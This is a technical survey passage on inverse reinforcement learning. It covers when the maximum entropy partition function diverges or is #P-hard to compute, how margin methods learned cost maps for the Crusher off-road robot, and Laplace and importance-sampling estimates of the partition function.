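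The linear form also depends on deterministic moves. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, stress that Todorov's reduction assumes an essentially unconstrained controller, and they give randomness from nature as an example of what breaks this assumption. Random moves break the linear form because the soft Bellman equations average −log Z over an action's possible results. If two states are equally likely, this puts the square root of Z₁ × Z₂ into the equation, which is not linear. The 2008 formula of Ziebart and colleagues averages Z itself, so it stays linear.

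Within Todorov's class, the learner may not need an inner problem. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, can recover the expert's policy, value function and cost function because a policy in this class uniquely determines the other two. The controlled probability of moving to a state is proportional to p × z. If an expert chooses between two neighbours that the random walk would visit equally often, and picks one 73% of the time, the neighbours' values differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The equation for v then gives the costs by simple arithmetic.

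### When the sum is infinite

A shortest path exists whenever the goal is reachable and all costs are positive. Positive costs are not enough for Z. About 8ⁿ paths with n moves leave a cell in the middle of a large grid, and if every move costs c, each of them has a weight of exp(−cn). Their total weight is

(8 × exp(−c))ⁿ

which shrinks as n grows only if c exceeds ln 8, or about 2.08. With c = 2.5, the total for each length is 66% of the total for the length before, and the sum over all lengths is finite. With c = 2, each total is 8% larger than the previous one. Only some of these paths end at the goal, and cells at the border have fewer than eight moves, but on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells this lowers the threshold only negligibly.

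Suppose a robot at a crossroads can either leave for the goal at a cost of 1 or drive one of two laps that each cost 0.5 and return it to the crossroads. The shortest path is to leave at once. The two laps have a combined weight of 2 × exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, so the total weight of the paths with a given number of laps grows by a factor of 1.21 with each additional lap, and Z is infinite.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that Z can diverge even if the reward of every state is negative. They add that if all the demonstrations reach the goal in a finite number of steps, Z is finite at the weights that best fit the demonstrations. But Z can still be infinite at weights tried during the search. Maximum Margin Planning starts from weights of zero, and LEARCH starts from a cost of 1 per step. On the grid, Z is infinite at both starting points, so a maximum entropy learner has to begin with higher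 costs and reject any update that takes them below the threshold.

The software may not report that Z diverges. A fixed horizon always gives a finite Z, but with c = 2 the total weight of paths with 2,000 moves is about 10⁶⁹ times that of the empty path, so the longest paths dominate the result and the expected counts depend on the chosen horizon. A linear solver also returns an answer. At the crossroads, it solves Z = 1.21 × Z + exp(−1) and returns −1.73, which must be wrong because a sum of exponentials cannot be negative. The same test works on any map where every state can reach every other without passing through the goal, because when Z diverges, any solution is negative in at least one state.

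The Pittsburgh road network has about three ways onward from each segment, so the same argument gives a threshold of roughly ln 3, or 1.1, per segment. Ziebart and colleagues' model learned a fixed penalty for every segment, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving. They describe it as a penalty on routes made of many short roads, but a penalty on each move also helps the sum converge. Their restriction to reasonably good paths is a further safeguard against divergence.

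### How far the soft minimum falls below the true one

For a finite number of paths K, the distance between the two minima has a simple bound. Let m be the lowest cost. The best path contributes exp(−m) to Z, and no other path contributes more, so Z lies between exp(−m) and K × exp(−m). Taking minus the logarithm gives

m − ln K ≤ −log Z ≤ m

In the three-path example, the limits are 1.90 and 3, and the soft minimum is 2.59.

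The bound is loose despite the logarithm, because K grows exponentially with the length of the paths, so ln K grows in proportion to that length, as the cost does. With 8ⁿ paths, ln K is 2.08n. When all lengths count, K is infinite and the bound gives no lower limit. Todorov provides a useful lower limit for grids by showing that the divergence cost never exceeds −log of the smallest probability in the random walk, which here is ln 8 per move. Together with the conversion c = q + ln 8, his model implies that the soft minimum for a goal s moves away lies between s × (c − ln 8) and s × c, provided that c is at least ln 8.

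The exact value is easy to work out if the goal is an entire column of a very wide grid. Three of a cell's eight neighbours are one column nearer, two are in the same column and three are one column further away. If Z shrinks by a factor λ with every column, the linear equations become

exp(c) = 3/λ + 2 + 3λ

and the smaller solution is the right one. The next table applies this to a column 300 moves away. The last column gives the average number of moves in the maximum entropy model, which equals the rate at which the soft minimum rises with c.

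| Cost per move | Lowest path cost | Soft minimum | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,166 | 304 |
| 3 | 900 | 530 | 353 |
| 2.2 | 660 | 173 | 741 |
| 2.1 | 630 | 70 | 1,723 |
| 2 | 600 | does not exist | – |

With c = 3, the 3³⁰⁰ equally short routes alone lower the soft minimum by 330, to 570, and the longer routes lower it by another 40. The table also shows how the learner determines the scale of the costs. If experts took 304 moves on average, the best fit would be c = 5, and if they took 353, it would be c = 3. A planner returns a 300-move path for every positive c, so the feature counts of its path cannot be used to determine the scale.

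Large values of the soft minimum cause underflow again. A solver for the linear system stores Z itself, not its logarithm, and with c = 3, Z is too small for double precision in any cell more than about 420 columns from the goal. Todorov gives every state outside the goal a cost ρ and shows that v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path as ρ grows. On a small grid with paths of up to 14 moves, ρ = 50 gave the exact lengths after rounding down. But for a path of 1,000 moves on an eight-neighbour grid, his bound guarantees the right length only if ρ exceeds about 2,080, and exp(−2,080) is zero in double precision. Even at ρ = 1, though, the small grid's values were almost exactly a scaled-up version of the true lengths (R² = 0.997), so a soft minimum can rank places correctly even when it is far from the true cost.

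### Where counting is harder than optimising

Both computations discussed so far take polynomial time. For some other structures, finding the best one is easy, but no known algorithm computes the sum over all of them in polynomial time.

Matchings are the standard example. Suppose two robots must go to two sites, one to each. The first robot's costs for the two sites are 1 and 2, and the second's are 3 and 1. The two assignments cost 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 3 = 5, so Z is exp(−2) + exp(−5). For n robots and n sites, Z is the sum over all n! assignments of the product of the exp(−cost) terms for each robot and its site. This sum is the permanent of the matrix of exp(−cost) values, which is defined like the determinant except that every term has a plus sign.

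Valiant (1979) proved in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* that computing the permanent is #P-complete, even if every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in #P, including counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Computer scientists consider such an algorithm very unlikely to exist. The best method Valiant knew for an n × n permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps, or more than 10¹⁸ for 60 robots. An algorithm can find the optimal assignment of those robots in about n³ steps, or 216,000.

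Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan (2006), in *Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections*, use this result to argue for margin training. Their problems include matching the words of an English sentence to those of its French translation, and separating objects from their background in laser scans by finding a minimum cut through a graph. In both, the best structure is easy to find, but computing the partition function is #P-complete. Margin training avoids this computation, which maximum likelihood training requires. They acknowledge that polynomial-time sampling algorithms can approximate Z for some of these models, but the polynomials have a high degree and, at the time, nobody had shown that the algorithms worked well for training. Ratliff and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they assume only that the learner can compute a maximum.

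Whether the argument extends to routes depends on which routes are allowed. A simple path visits no state more than once. Valiant (1979) showed in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* that counting the simple paths between two points of a graph is #P-complete. Counting simple paths of a given length remains #P-complete on subgraphs of a two-dimensional grid, which resemble a robot's map with obstacles. Finding the shortest simple path is still easy if all costs are positive, because loops only add cost, so the shortest path never repeats a state. A planner can therefore ignore the restriction to simple paths. An algorithm that sums over only simple paths has to track which states each partial path has visited, and the number of possible sets of visited states is exponential in the size of the map.

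The Z of maximum entropy learning avoids this difficulty by including paths that repeat states. The possible continuations then depend only on the current state, as the backward pass requires. Such sums are much easier to compute. *Counting Problems Computationally Equivalent to Computing the Determinant* (Toda, 1991) shows that adding up the powers of a graph's adjacency matrix, which counts paths with repetitions up to a given length, is equivalent in difficulty to computing a determinant. The same holds for counting the paths in a graph without loops, or only the shortest paths in any graph. The linear system for Z also reduces to determinants, since Cramer's rule gives each Z(s) as a ratio of two of them. The hardness argument of Taskar and colleagues therefore supports margin learning for matchings and cuts but not for ordinary route planning, where margin learning has an advantage because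 a planner can skip states and avoid sweeps.

Allowing repeated states does change the model, however. On a map of four cells in a square, where each cell touches the other three, only five paths lead from a given cell to the goal without repeating a cell: one with one move, two with two and two with three. If paths can repeat cells, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths with n moves, and Z is exp(−c) / (1 − 2 × exp(−c)). Paths that visit a cell twice then have only 0.5% of the probability when c = 3, but 47% when c = 1, so the model with c = 1 would be a poor fit for a driver who never goes in circles.

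## Learning cost maps for field robots with existing planners

Crusher is a six-wheeled off-road vehicle developed for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes its task as driving safely through natural terrain, between waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart, as quickly as possible. The vehicle can cross ditches, climb over large boulders and push through dense vegetation, so the terrain doesn't divide neatly into passable and impassable. Its planner has to weigh one kind of terrain against another, such as how far to drive through thick bushes to avoid a small ditch.

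A cost map supplies these rates as one number per grid cell, and Crusher combines two such maps. Before a test, software extracts features from satellite images and aerial laser scans, and a cost function turns them into a map of the whole site. During the drive, a second cost function maps only the vehicle's surroundings, using constantly changing data from its own lasers and cameras. Field D*, a relative of A*, plans on the combined map. It interpolates between grid cells, so its paths can cross a cell's border at any point. Silver and Bagnell, in *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, credit its careful caching with making real-time replanning possible. A local planner then chooses short manoeuvres that the vehicle can drive.

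Engineers originally tuned both cost functions by hand. Over about three years, they changed the structure of the onboard function 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times, according to version control logs. Silver and colleagues replaced this hand tuning with LEARCH, the margin method that learns the logarithm of the cost, and used the robot's own planners for the inner problem. For the overhead map, a person draws example paths on a satellite image.

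### Counting visits the way the planner does

LEARCH compares how often the planned and demonstrated paths visit each kind of terrain. With plain A*, a path either includes a cell or it doesn't. Field D* paths can clip the corner of a cell or cross it diagonally, so the planner multiplies each cell's cost by the distance travelled through it, which can be anything up to √2 cell widths. The learner therefore has to weight visits by distance too. If a path clips a bush for 0.3 of a cell width, that counts as 0.3 of a visit. Counting it as a full visit would more than triple its influence on the update.

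The planner also accounts for the size of the vehicle by averaging the costs within a set radius of each cell. Suppose it averages over nine cells, eight of grass with a cost of 1 and one containing a rock with a cost of 100. Crossing the middle cell then costs 12, even if the path never touches the rock. For each cell width travelled there, the learner must assign a ninth of a visit to the rock and eight ninths to the grass. Otherwise, it would attribute to the grass a cost that comes almost entirely from the rock.

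The margin method still works with both adjustments because the planner's path cost remains a weighted sum of cell costs. Some planners use the highest cost under the vehicle instead of the average. The learner can handle this by assigning the whole visit to the highest-cost cell, but Ratliff and colleagues point out that this makes the objective non-convex.

### Demonstrations that no cost map can reproduce

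People often steer farther around obstacles than the planner would. If the extra ground is uniform grass, no positive cost for grass makes the longer route optimal. Suppose the demonstration covers 110 m of grass and the planned path 100 m. The ordinary update lowers the cost of grass in proportion to the 10 m difference. Neither path changes on the next pass, so the update lowers the cost again. This continues indefinitely and can undo what the learner has inferred from better demonstrations.

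The remedy is to normalise the two sets of visits before subtracting them. In the grass example, dividing each by its total gives 110/110 − 100/100 = 0, so the demonstration no longer lowers the cost. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the normalised method raised the cost of grass by about 12% and allowed the learner to reproduce a second demonstration, which the first had previously prevented. Normalisation made little difference with simulated demonstrations, which a planner had generated from a known cost map, but it clearly improved performance on validation paths when people had drawn the demonstrations.

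The theoretical guarantee depends on how the visits are normalised. Ratliff and colleagues divide each set of visits by its Euclidean length and prove that the new correction has a positive inner product with the old one unless the two sets are proportional, so a sufficiently small step along it still reduces the original objective. Silver and colleagues divide by the total number of visits and claim the same result, but the claim is false, and their proof does not cover the general case.

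For example, suppose the demonstration covers 20 m of grass and 4 m of road, and the planned path covers 10 m of grass and 1 m of road. The ordinary correction lowers both costs, by amounts proportional to 10 and 3. Grass makes up 83% of the demonstration but 91% of the planned path, so the correction based on totals raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of road by the same amount. The inner product of the two corrections is negative. The correction based on totals may be the better update, since the demonstrator used relatively more road, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce the margin objective. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two normalisations give similar results in practice.

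Normalisation helps with demonstrations that are too long overall, but small wobbles are a separate problem. If a drawn path passes slightly too close to some trees, the learner infers that trees have a low cost. The solution is to treat the demonstration as the centre of a corridor. At each update, the planner finds the lowest-cost path within the corridor, and the learner uses it in place of the original demonstration. In one example, smoothing the paths this way tripled the average learned cost of trees.

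The corridor requires a second planner run per demonstration, though over a much smaller area. It also makes the objective non-convex, because the path used as the demonstration now depends on the costs. Silver and colleagues found that the non-convexity did little harm when they trained on more than a few examples. Narrow corridors improved validation loss, while wide ones smoothed away important details. With onboard data the benefit was small, since the corridor's width changed the loss by less than 0.02.

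### Drawn paths against hand-tuned maps

The main offline comparison used satellite images of a site of about 60 square kilometres at a resolution of 60 cm, or roughly 170 million cells. Engineers had already made a cost map of the site by classifying the terrain and choosing a cost for each class. A team member who had not worked on the overhead maps supplied the validation paths.

The loss measures how far the planned path lies from the nearest part of the demonstration, on a scale from 0 to nearly 1. It averaged 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one. Silver and colleagues describe the learned map's loss as 23% lower, but it is 18% lower by these figures. The discrepancy probably arose because the engineered map's loss is 23% higher than the learned map's. The learned map was clearly better, although a loss of 0.551 means many of its paths still differed noticeably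 from the expert's.

A smaller test, on 2 square kilometres, helps to explain the improvement.

| Method | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classify terrain, then tune the costs by hand | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Classify terrain, then learn the costs | 52 minutes | 0.52 |
| Learn the costs from the original features | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

The middle time assumes 40 minutes for classification plus the same 12 minutes of drawing. Learning the cost of each of the five classes from paths reduced the loss by 0.04. Skipping classification reduced it by a further 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from information lost in classification. An engineer would struggle to use this information because there are too many features to tune by hand.

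Complex cost functions such as neural networks and regression trees often fitted the training paths more closely than simpler ones but did worse on validation paths. The best compromise was a mostly linear function with a few small trees added as extra features. Ratliff and colleagues note that engineers tended to write similar functions, with a general linear rule and a few exceptions.

Crusher then used the learned maps in the field. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reports more than 300 km of autonomous driving, and the total later passed 600 km in sponsor-monitored tests. This shows that the maps were good enough for routine use, but not that they were better than the engineered ones. Only two field experiments compared them directly, by running Crusher over the same course with different overhead maps.

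| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

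Crusher drove 2% to 3% further with the learned maps but incurred 23% less cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. Silver and colleagues treated each section between waypoints as a separate trial and found that the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5% level, but the improvement in speed only at the 10% level.

The costs in this table come from Crusher's own perception system, which still used a hand-tuned cost function at the time. Ratliff and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the onboard sensors record the ground in far more detail than a satellite does, and that years of testing had shown the function to work well. Still, the scores measure how well each route agreed with that cost function rather than its danger by an independent measure. The highest cost is also a fragile statistic because it depends on a single moment of the drive. On the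 second course, it was more than twice as high with the engineered map as with no map, although the total cost was lower.

### Training with the wrong planner

Onboard data are harder to learn from because the robot does not know the whole map when it plans. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, extended the method to such data. They replay the recorded sensor data and treat each time step of a drive as a separate planning problem, which uses only what the robot had sensed by then and takes the rest of the drive as the demonstration. The learner counts visits only in the cells the robot had sensed. Because they record raw data, they can also change the features without collecting new demonstrations.

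The rest of the drive isn't always what the driver intended. A driver who heads into a dead end and then backs out was planning to go straight on, so the time steps before the driver discovered the dead end would teach the robot to avoid the open ground ahead. To find such steps, Silver and colleagues first fit an unusually flexible cost function to a single drive, then remove any step that still violates its margin far more than the others. In one test, this removed about 10% of the steps, which improved the fit to the remaining steps and slightly improved validation loss.

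The training set contained about 3 km of driving by three operators and took only a few hours of their time. Silver and colleagues then had to choose which of the robot's two planners to train with, Field D* or the local planner. The local planner considers a fairly small set of short manoeuvres and completes each with a Field D* path to the goal. It often can't reproduce a human manoeuvre in a single planning cycle. In one version, they therefore replaced each demonstration with the most similar option available to the local planner, using a preliminary cost function to judge similarity. They compared all the versions over 295 sections between waypoints each, more than 150 km in total.

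| Onboard cost function | Commanded speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Safety stops per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with Field D* alone | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner and replaced demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

Training with Field D* alone doubled the number of emergency stops for safety, from about 8 to 16. Field D* can turn freely, so fairly low costs are enough to steer it around an obstacle. The local planner needs a wide turn, which adds to the cost of its path, so with the same cost map it may steer the vehicle too close to the obstacle or over it. The last version drove faster than the engineered one and changed direction less often, with no significant difference in safety stops. This is good evidence that a cost map that works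 for one planner can be wrong for another, even on the same vehicle.

The cost functions in these tests score only terrain, so they can't express a driver's preference for gentle turns, for example. *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (Silver, 2010) extends the approach to driving styles and preferences among manoeuvres.

### Did the cost of computing Z decide the method?

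The earlier operation counts give some support to the explanation that robots like Crusher used margin methods because summing over all paths was too slow. Those counts were for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, which at Crusher's overhead resolution covers a square 600 m across, about the right size for one section between waypoints. Silver and colleagues trained on up to 40 drawn paths. At the same speeds, 40 paths and 100 updates would take about 2 hours of planning with Dijkstra's algorithm, or about 15 days of computing the sums on a single processor. A better solver or more processors would have shortened the 15 days, but the difference is large enough to matter to an engineering team.

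Ratliff and colleagues also write that using LEARCH on any problem "requires the existence of efficient MDP solvers", but they are describing a limit of their own method, not comparing it with maximum entropy learning. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends building on the sophisticated planners that robots already have. He is arguing against learners that copy actions without planning, whereas a maximum entropy learner, like LEARCH, produces a cost map that the same planner can use after training.

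The explanation fits the small problems in the same research programme less well. In *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa trained LittleDog, a four-legged robot, to choose its next foothold. The robot scores each of the 961 positions in a 31 by 31 square by features such as how far the leg has to stretch, how stable the resulting stance would be and the shape of the ground. From a human operator's choices, it learned to step into cracks in the rock, which hold the foot more firmly.

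They used the same method to choose how a three-fingered hand should grip an object from a given direction. The hand's rotation, the spread of its fingers and its distance from the object gave 2,496 combinations. The demonstrations were 23 grasps made in simulation. In each test, they trained on 22 grasps and held out the other one.

In both studies, the program found the best option by scoring every one. With those scores, computing Z takes at most 2,496 exponentials and additions, and the expected features are a weighted average over the same options. The researchers used a margin method, but the probabilistic alternative would have added almost no computation.

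The reason they give concerns how errors are penalised, not speed. With thousands of options, many are nearly equivalent, but a standard margin classifier penalises all wrong options equally. Like the smoothed loss for paths, their loss grows with the distance between footholds. For grasps, it compares fingertip positions, so two hand settings that produce almost the same grip count as similar.

These are choices of a single foothold or grip. The textbook draft *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a later use of LEARCH to train a footstep planner for very rough ground. Ten steps with 961 options each give about 7 × 10²⁹ sequences, so summing over them could have been an obstacle there.

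The local planner on Crusher also fits the explanation poorly. It already computes a cost for each manoeuvre, which includes the cost of the rest of the route. A model that assigned probabilities to these manoeuvres could have used those costs, much as the action-based model in the taxi study did, without summing over every path on the map.

Timing is a simpler explanation. Crusher's developers field-tested an early version of the margin method in 2006, and LEARCH became their standard way of making overhead maps during 2007 and 2008. Ziebart and colleagues did not publish maximum entropy learning until 2008, when the margin method was already in use on a working robot.

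The margin and maximum entropy methods came from overlapping groups of researchers. Drew Bagnell co-wrote the original margin paper and the work on Crusher, as well as the 2008 maximum entropy paper and its causal successor by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues cite the 2008 paper and thank Ziebart for discussions. They credit his method with resolving the ambiguity in matching feature counts, and note that it returns a stochastic policy, whereas LEARCH returns a deterministic one. They also object that matching feature counts makes no sense when the cost function is nonlinear. This objection was reasonable for the method as published, but the later derivation from maximum likelihood allows nonlinear costs.

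Silver and colleagues explain most directly why they use the margin framework. They say that Abbeel and Ng's method produces a random mixture of policies, whereas the margin method gives one deterministic solution and an upper bound on the mismatch between planned and demonstrated behaviour. They do not cite the maximum entropy papers, and neither they nor Ratliff and colleagues mention the amount of computation Z requires as a reason for their choice.

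The documented reasons are therefore the single plan, the bound on the mismatch, the flexible loss, nonlinear costs and the reuse of planners. The computation required may also have discouraged the group from switching to maximum entropy learning, but this is an inference. It is plausible for large overhead maps but implausible for single footholds and grasps.

The need to match the planner probably mattered at least as much, though this is also an inference. LEARCH can treat Field D* almost as a black box, as long as it counts visits correctly. Soft value iteration would need its own model of the robot's available moves, and Field D* has no finite list of moves because its paths can cross a cell border at any point. The learner would have to train on a simplified grid, and Field D* would then plan with the resulting costs. The safety stops show that a mismatch between planners can cause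 problems, although nobody tested this particular mismatch on Crusher.

### Maximum entropy learning on grid maps

Some of the same researchers did use maximum entropy learning on a robot's grid map when they needed probabilities. In 2009, Ziebart, Ratliff, Bagnell and several co-authors used it to predict where pedestrians would walk, so that a robot could plan a route that stayed out of their way. A single lowest-cost path is a poor prediction because a person may have several possible destinations and several good routes to each. The robot needs to know how likely each part of the floor is to be occupied, and state visitation frequencies provide this information directly.

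Because the model learns costs for features of the environment, it can also predict movement after someone rearranges the furniture, or in a different building. Crusher relied on the same kind of generalisation at new test sites. But the sum over paths is part of this model's output, so it would still be needed after training even if a planner replaced it during training.

Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Oxford applied the method to urban driving in papers from 2016 and 2017. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a convolutional neural network, which takes a grid of sensor data and returns a cost for every cell. Their data included more than 25,000 demonstrated trajectories from over 120 km of driving. The learned cost maps outperformed a carefully hand-designed cost map, and existing motion planners could use them.

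The network complicates training only slightly. The learner still compares demonstrated with expected visits, now cell by cell, and backpropagates the difference to update the network's weights. In the three-path example, the first stretch of grass has 0.910 expected visits and no demonstrated ones, so the update raises its cost. LEARCH would pass a similar signal to its regression model, but it would count whole visits along a single planned path instead of fractional visits across all paths.

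The size of the map largely determines whether such training is practical. A grid with a tenth as many cells along each side has a hundredth as many cells in total and needs a tenth as many sweeps to cross, so the two passes take a thousandth of the work. On a local map of 100 by 100 cells, with a horizon of 200 moves, they examine about 32 million moves, which takes about a third of a second at the speed assumed for the overhead map. A robot that learns from its immediate surroundings can therefore compute an exact sum for each demonstration, even if the same calculation over a whole test site would take far too long.

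## Estimating the partition function when it cannot be computed exactly

A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives 10²⁸ states, far too many for the tables that the backward and forward passes need. The partition function Z becomes an integral of exp(−cost) over every sequence of motor commands. To estimate Z, the learner can expand the cost around the demonstration, average over sampled paths, or run a planner several times on randomly altered costs.

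### Expanding the cost around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use the Laplace approximation, which treats a distribution as a Gaussian near one of its peaks. They assume deterministic dynamics, so the start and the sequence of actions u fix the whole path. The cost of a slightly different sequence, u + δ, is approximately

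cost(u + δ) ≈ cost(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the path's cost with respect to the actions and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the cost curves. (The paper uses rewards, so its signs are reversed.) With this quadratic cost, Z is a Gaussian integral with a known solution, and the log probability of the demonstration is

log P(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

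where d is the number of action variables. The quantity ½ gᵀH⁻¹g is the amount that the expert could still have saved through small changes to the path, according to the quadratic model. The second term favours cost functions that rise steeply around the demonstration. Without it, the learner could remove the penalty by shrinking every weight to zero.

Suppose a task consists of a single push of strength u, with cost (w/2)(u − 2)², and the expert pushes with strength 1.5. Then g is −0.5w, H is w, and the log probability is −0.125w + ½ log w − 0.92. This equals −1.04 for w = 1, −0.73 for w = 4 and −1.53 for w = 16. A weight of 4 fits best, because a lower weight gives too much probability to larger errors and a higher one gives too little to an error of 0.5. The approximation is exact here because the cost is quadratic.

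The learner never calls a planner. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute g and H for each demonstration under the current weights.
2. Solve the linear system Hx = g and compute the determinant of H.
3. Add up the log probabilities and compute their gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with a standard optimiser.

Solving the linear system takes most of the time, and that time grows with the cube of d. For 100 time steps and seven motors, d is 700 and d³ is 343 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. Levine and Koltun also derive a version that ignores the curvature of the dynamics and takes time proportional to the length of the path. Both versions gave similar results in their tests.

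The method fails when the cost curves downwards in some direction at the demonstration. If the determinant of H is then zero or negative, its logarithm is undefined. But two downward directions give a positive determinant, so a program should check that every eigenvalue of H is positive. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature whose Hessian is the identity matrix, double its weight until H is positive definite for every demonstration, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero during training. Reducing it too quickly makes the computation unstable. The formula printed in their paper has the determinant of the reward's Hessian where the derivation has the determinant of the negative of that Hessian, so using the printed formula means taking the logarithm of a negative number whenever d is odd.

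### What a local method cannot see

The approximation omits paths far from the demonstration. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the expert goes left, and the current cost function assigns the right-hand route a cost that is lower by 3. If the cost function has the same shape around both routes, the right-hand route contributes exp(3), or about 20, times as much to Z as the left-hand one. Leaving it out overstates the probability of the demonstration by a factor of about 21, and the gradient contains no signal that the right-hand route's cost is too low.

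Ignoring the other route helps if the expert did not compare the two routes either. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. A method that assumes global optimality would fit the reward to the choice of route, whereas the local method learns only from the turns.

They tested this on a navigation task in which the agent moves continuously across a plane with one attractive region and four bad ones. Some demonstrations were globally optimal, while others came from optimising a random initial path until no small change improved it. The linear-reward and nonlinear-reward versions of their method both converged to the correct policy with either kind of demonstration. Maximum entropy learning on a discretised grid did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many it received.

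On a simulated arm, the discretised method became intractable with more than two links, while the local method's running time grew moderately and its rewards stayed about as accurate. The researchers also learned three driving styles from human demonstrations in a continuous simulator. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the person, but the learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, against 115.3. The paper describes the learned and human statistics as similar, which overstates the match for the tailgater.

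The method needs both a known, deterministic model of the dynamics and features with usable derivatives. A feature such as "the plate has touched the rack" jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivatives provide little useful information.

### Estimating Z from samples

Sampling requires no derivatives of the cost with respect to the actions, and in some versions no model of the dynamics. If a sampler draws M paths and q(path) is the probability or density with which it draws each one, importance sampling estimates Z as

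Z ≈ (1/M) × sum over the sampled paths of exp(−cost) / q(path)

Each term of the sum is the path's weight. Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler draws each path, so a path drawn twice as often counts half as much each time. The gradient is again the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts, which are the weighted average over the samples.

In the three-path example with weights of (1, 1), a uniform sampler has q = 1/3 for every path. If it draws two paths and they happen to be A and B, the estimate is

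½ × (3 × 0.0067 + 3 × 0.0183) = 0.038

which is about half the true value of 0.075, because C is missing. The estimated correction is (−1.46, 2.19) instead of (−2.49, 4.06).

Such errors average out in Z but not in log Z, which the objective contains. Over all nine ways to draw two paths, the estimates of Z average exactly 0.0748, but their logarithms average −2.75, compared with a true log Z of −2.59. An underestimate of Z lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it, so the estimated log Z is too low on average and the demonstrations look more probable than they are. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, so 20 draws would reduce it here from 0.16 to about 0.013.

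### When a few paths carry all the weight

Weights can differ by orders of magnitude, because the cost is in the exponent. If one path has nearly all the weight, the estimate depends on that path alone, however many others the learner has drawn. The usual measure of this weight collapse is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals M when all weights are the same and 1 when a single path has all the weight. One draw each of A, B and C gives 1.96.

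Long paths make collapse likely. Suppose a sampler's paths are all equally probable, and each time step adds an independent random amount to the cost with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 25 steps, the costs have a standard deviation of 1.5. If they are approximately normal, the effective sample size is about M exp(−1.5²), or 10% of M. After 100 steps, the standard deviation is 3 and the effective sample size is about M exp(−9), which is about one when M is 10,000.

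A high effective sample size does not prove that the estimate is good, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread over the paths in the sample. The sample of only A and B has an effective size of 1.65 out of a possible 2, even though it misses C, which has two thirds of the probability. Repeating the estimate with a different sampler is a better test for missing paths.

### Samplers that stay fixed

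Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling to avoid modelling the dynamics. They choose a baseline policy and look for the distribution over paths that is closest to the baseline's while matching the demonstrated feature counts to within a tolerance. In terms of costs, the solution is

P(path) = Q(path) × exp(−cost) / Z

where Q is the path's probability under the baseline policy. Q is the product of the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The sampler's paths come from the same world, so the transition probabilities are in q too and cancel. The weight that remains is exp(−cost) times the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, which the learner can compute without knowing how the world responds to an action. This keeps the treatment of luck from the 2008 formula, however, because the cost still reweights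 random outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

The experiments compare this method with a margin learner that also lacks a model, an adaptation that Boularias and colleagues themselves call naive. Because it could not plan, the margin learner had to find a new policy by reinforcement learning after every change of the weights, which required many extra trials each time. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and 10 demonstrations, it performed worse than the relative entropy method. The margin method loses its usual computational advantage here because its inner problem is easy only if a fast planner exists, whereas the sampled method can reuse one batch of paths for every update.

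They also tried ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture, used 10 as demonstrations and learned weights for 290 features. To test the learned reward, they started a policy search from slightly altered versions of the other seven movements, which no longer caught the ball. In simulation, the resulting policies succeeded every time once the reward learner had 1,000 sampled paths, while the margin learner needed more paths.

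Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, use path integral inverse reinforcement learning, which samples paths close to the demonstrations. Like the Laplace approximation, it therefore assumes only that the expert is locally optimal. The objective is convex, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights removes features that contribute little. They applied the method to choosing among arm postures that put the hand in the same place, and to planning grasps.

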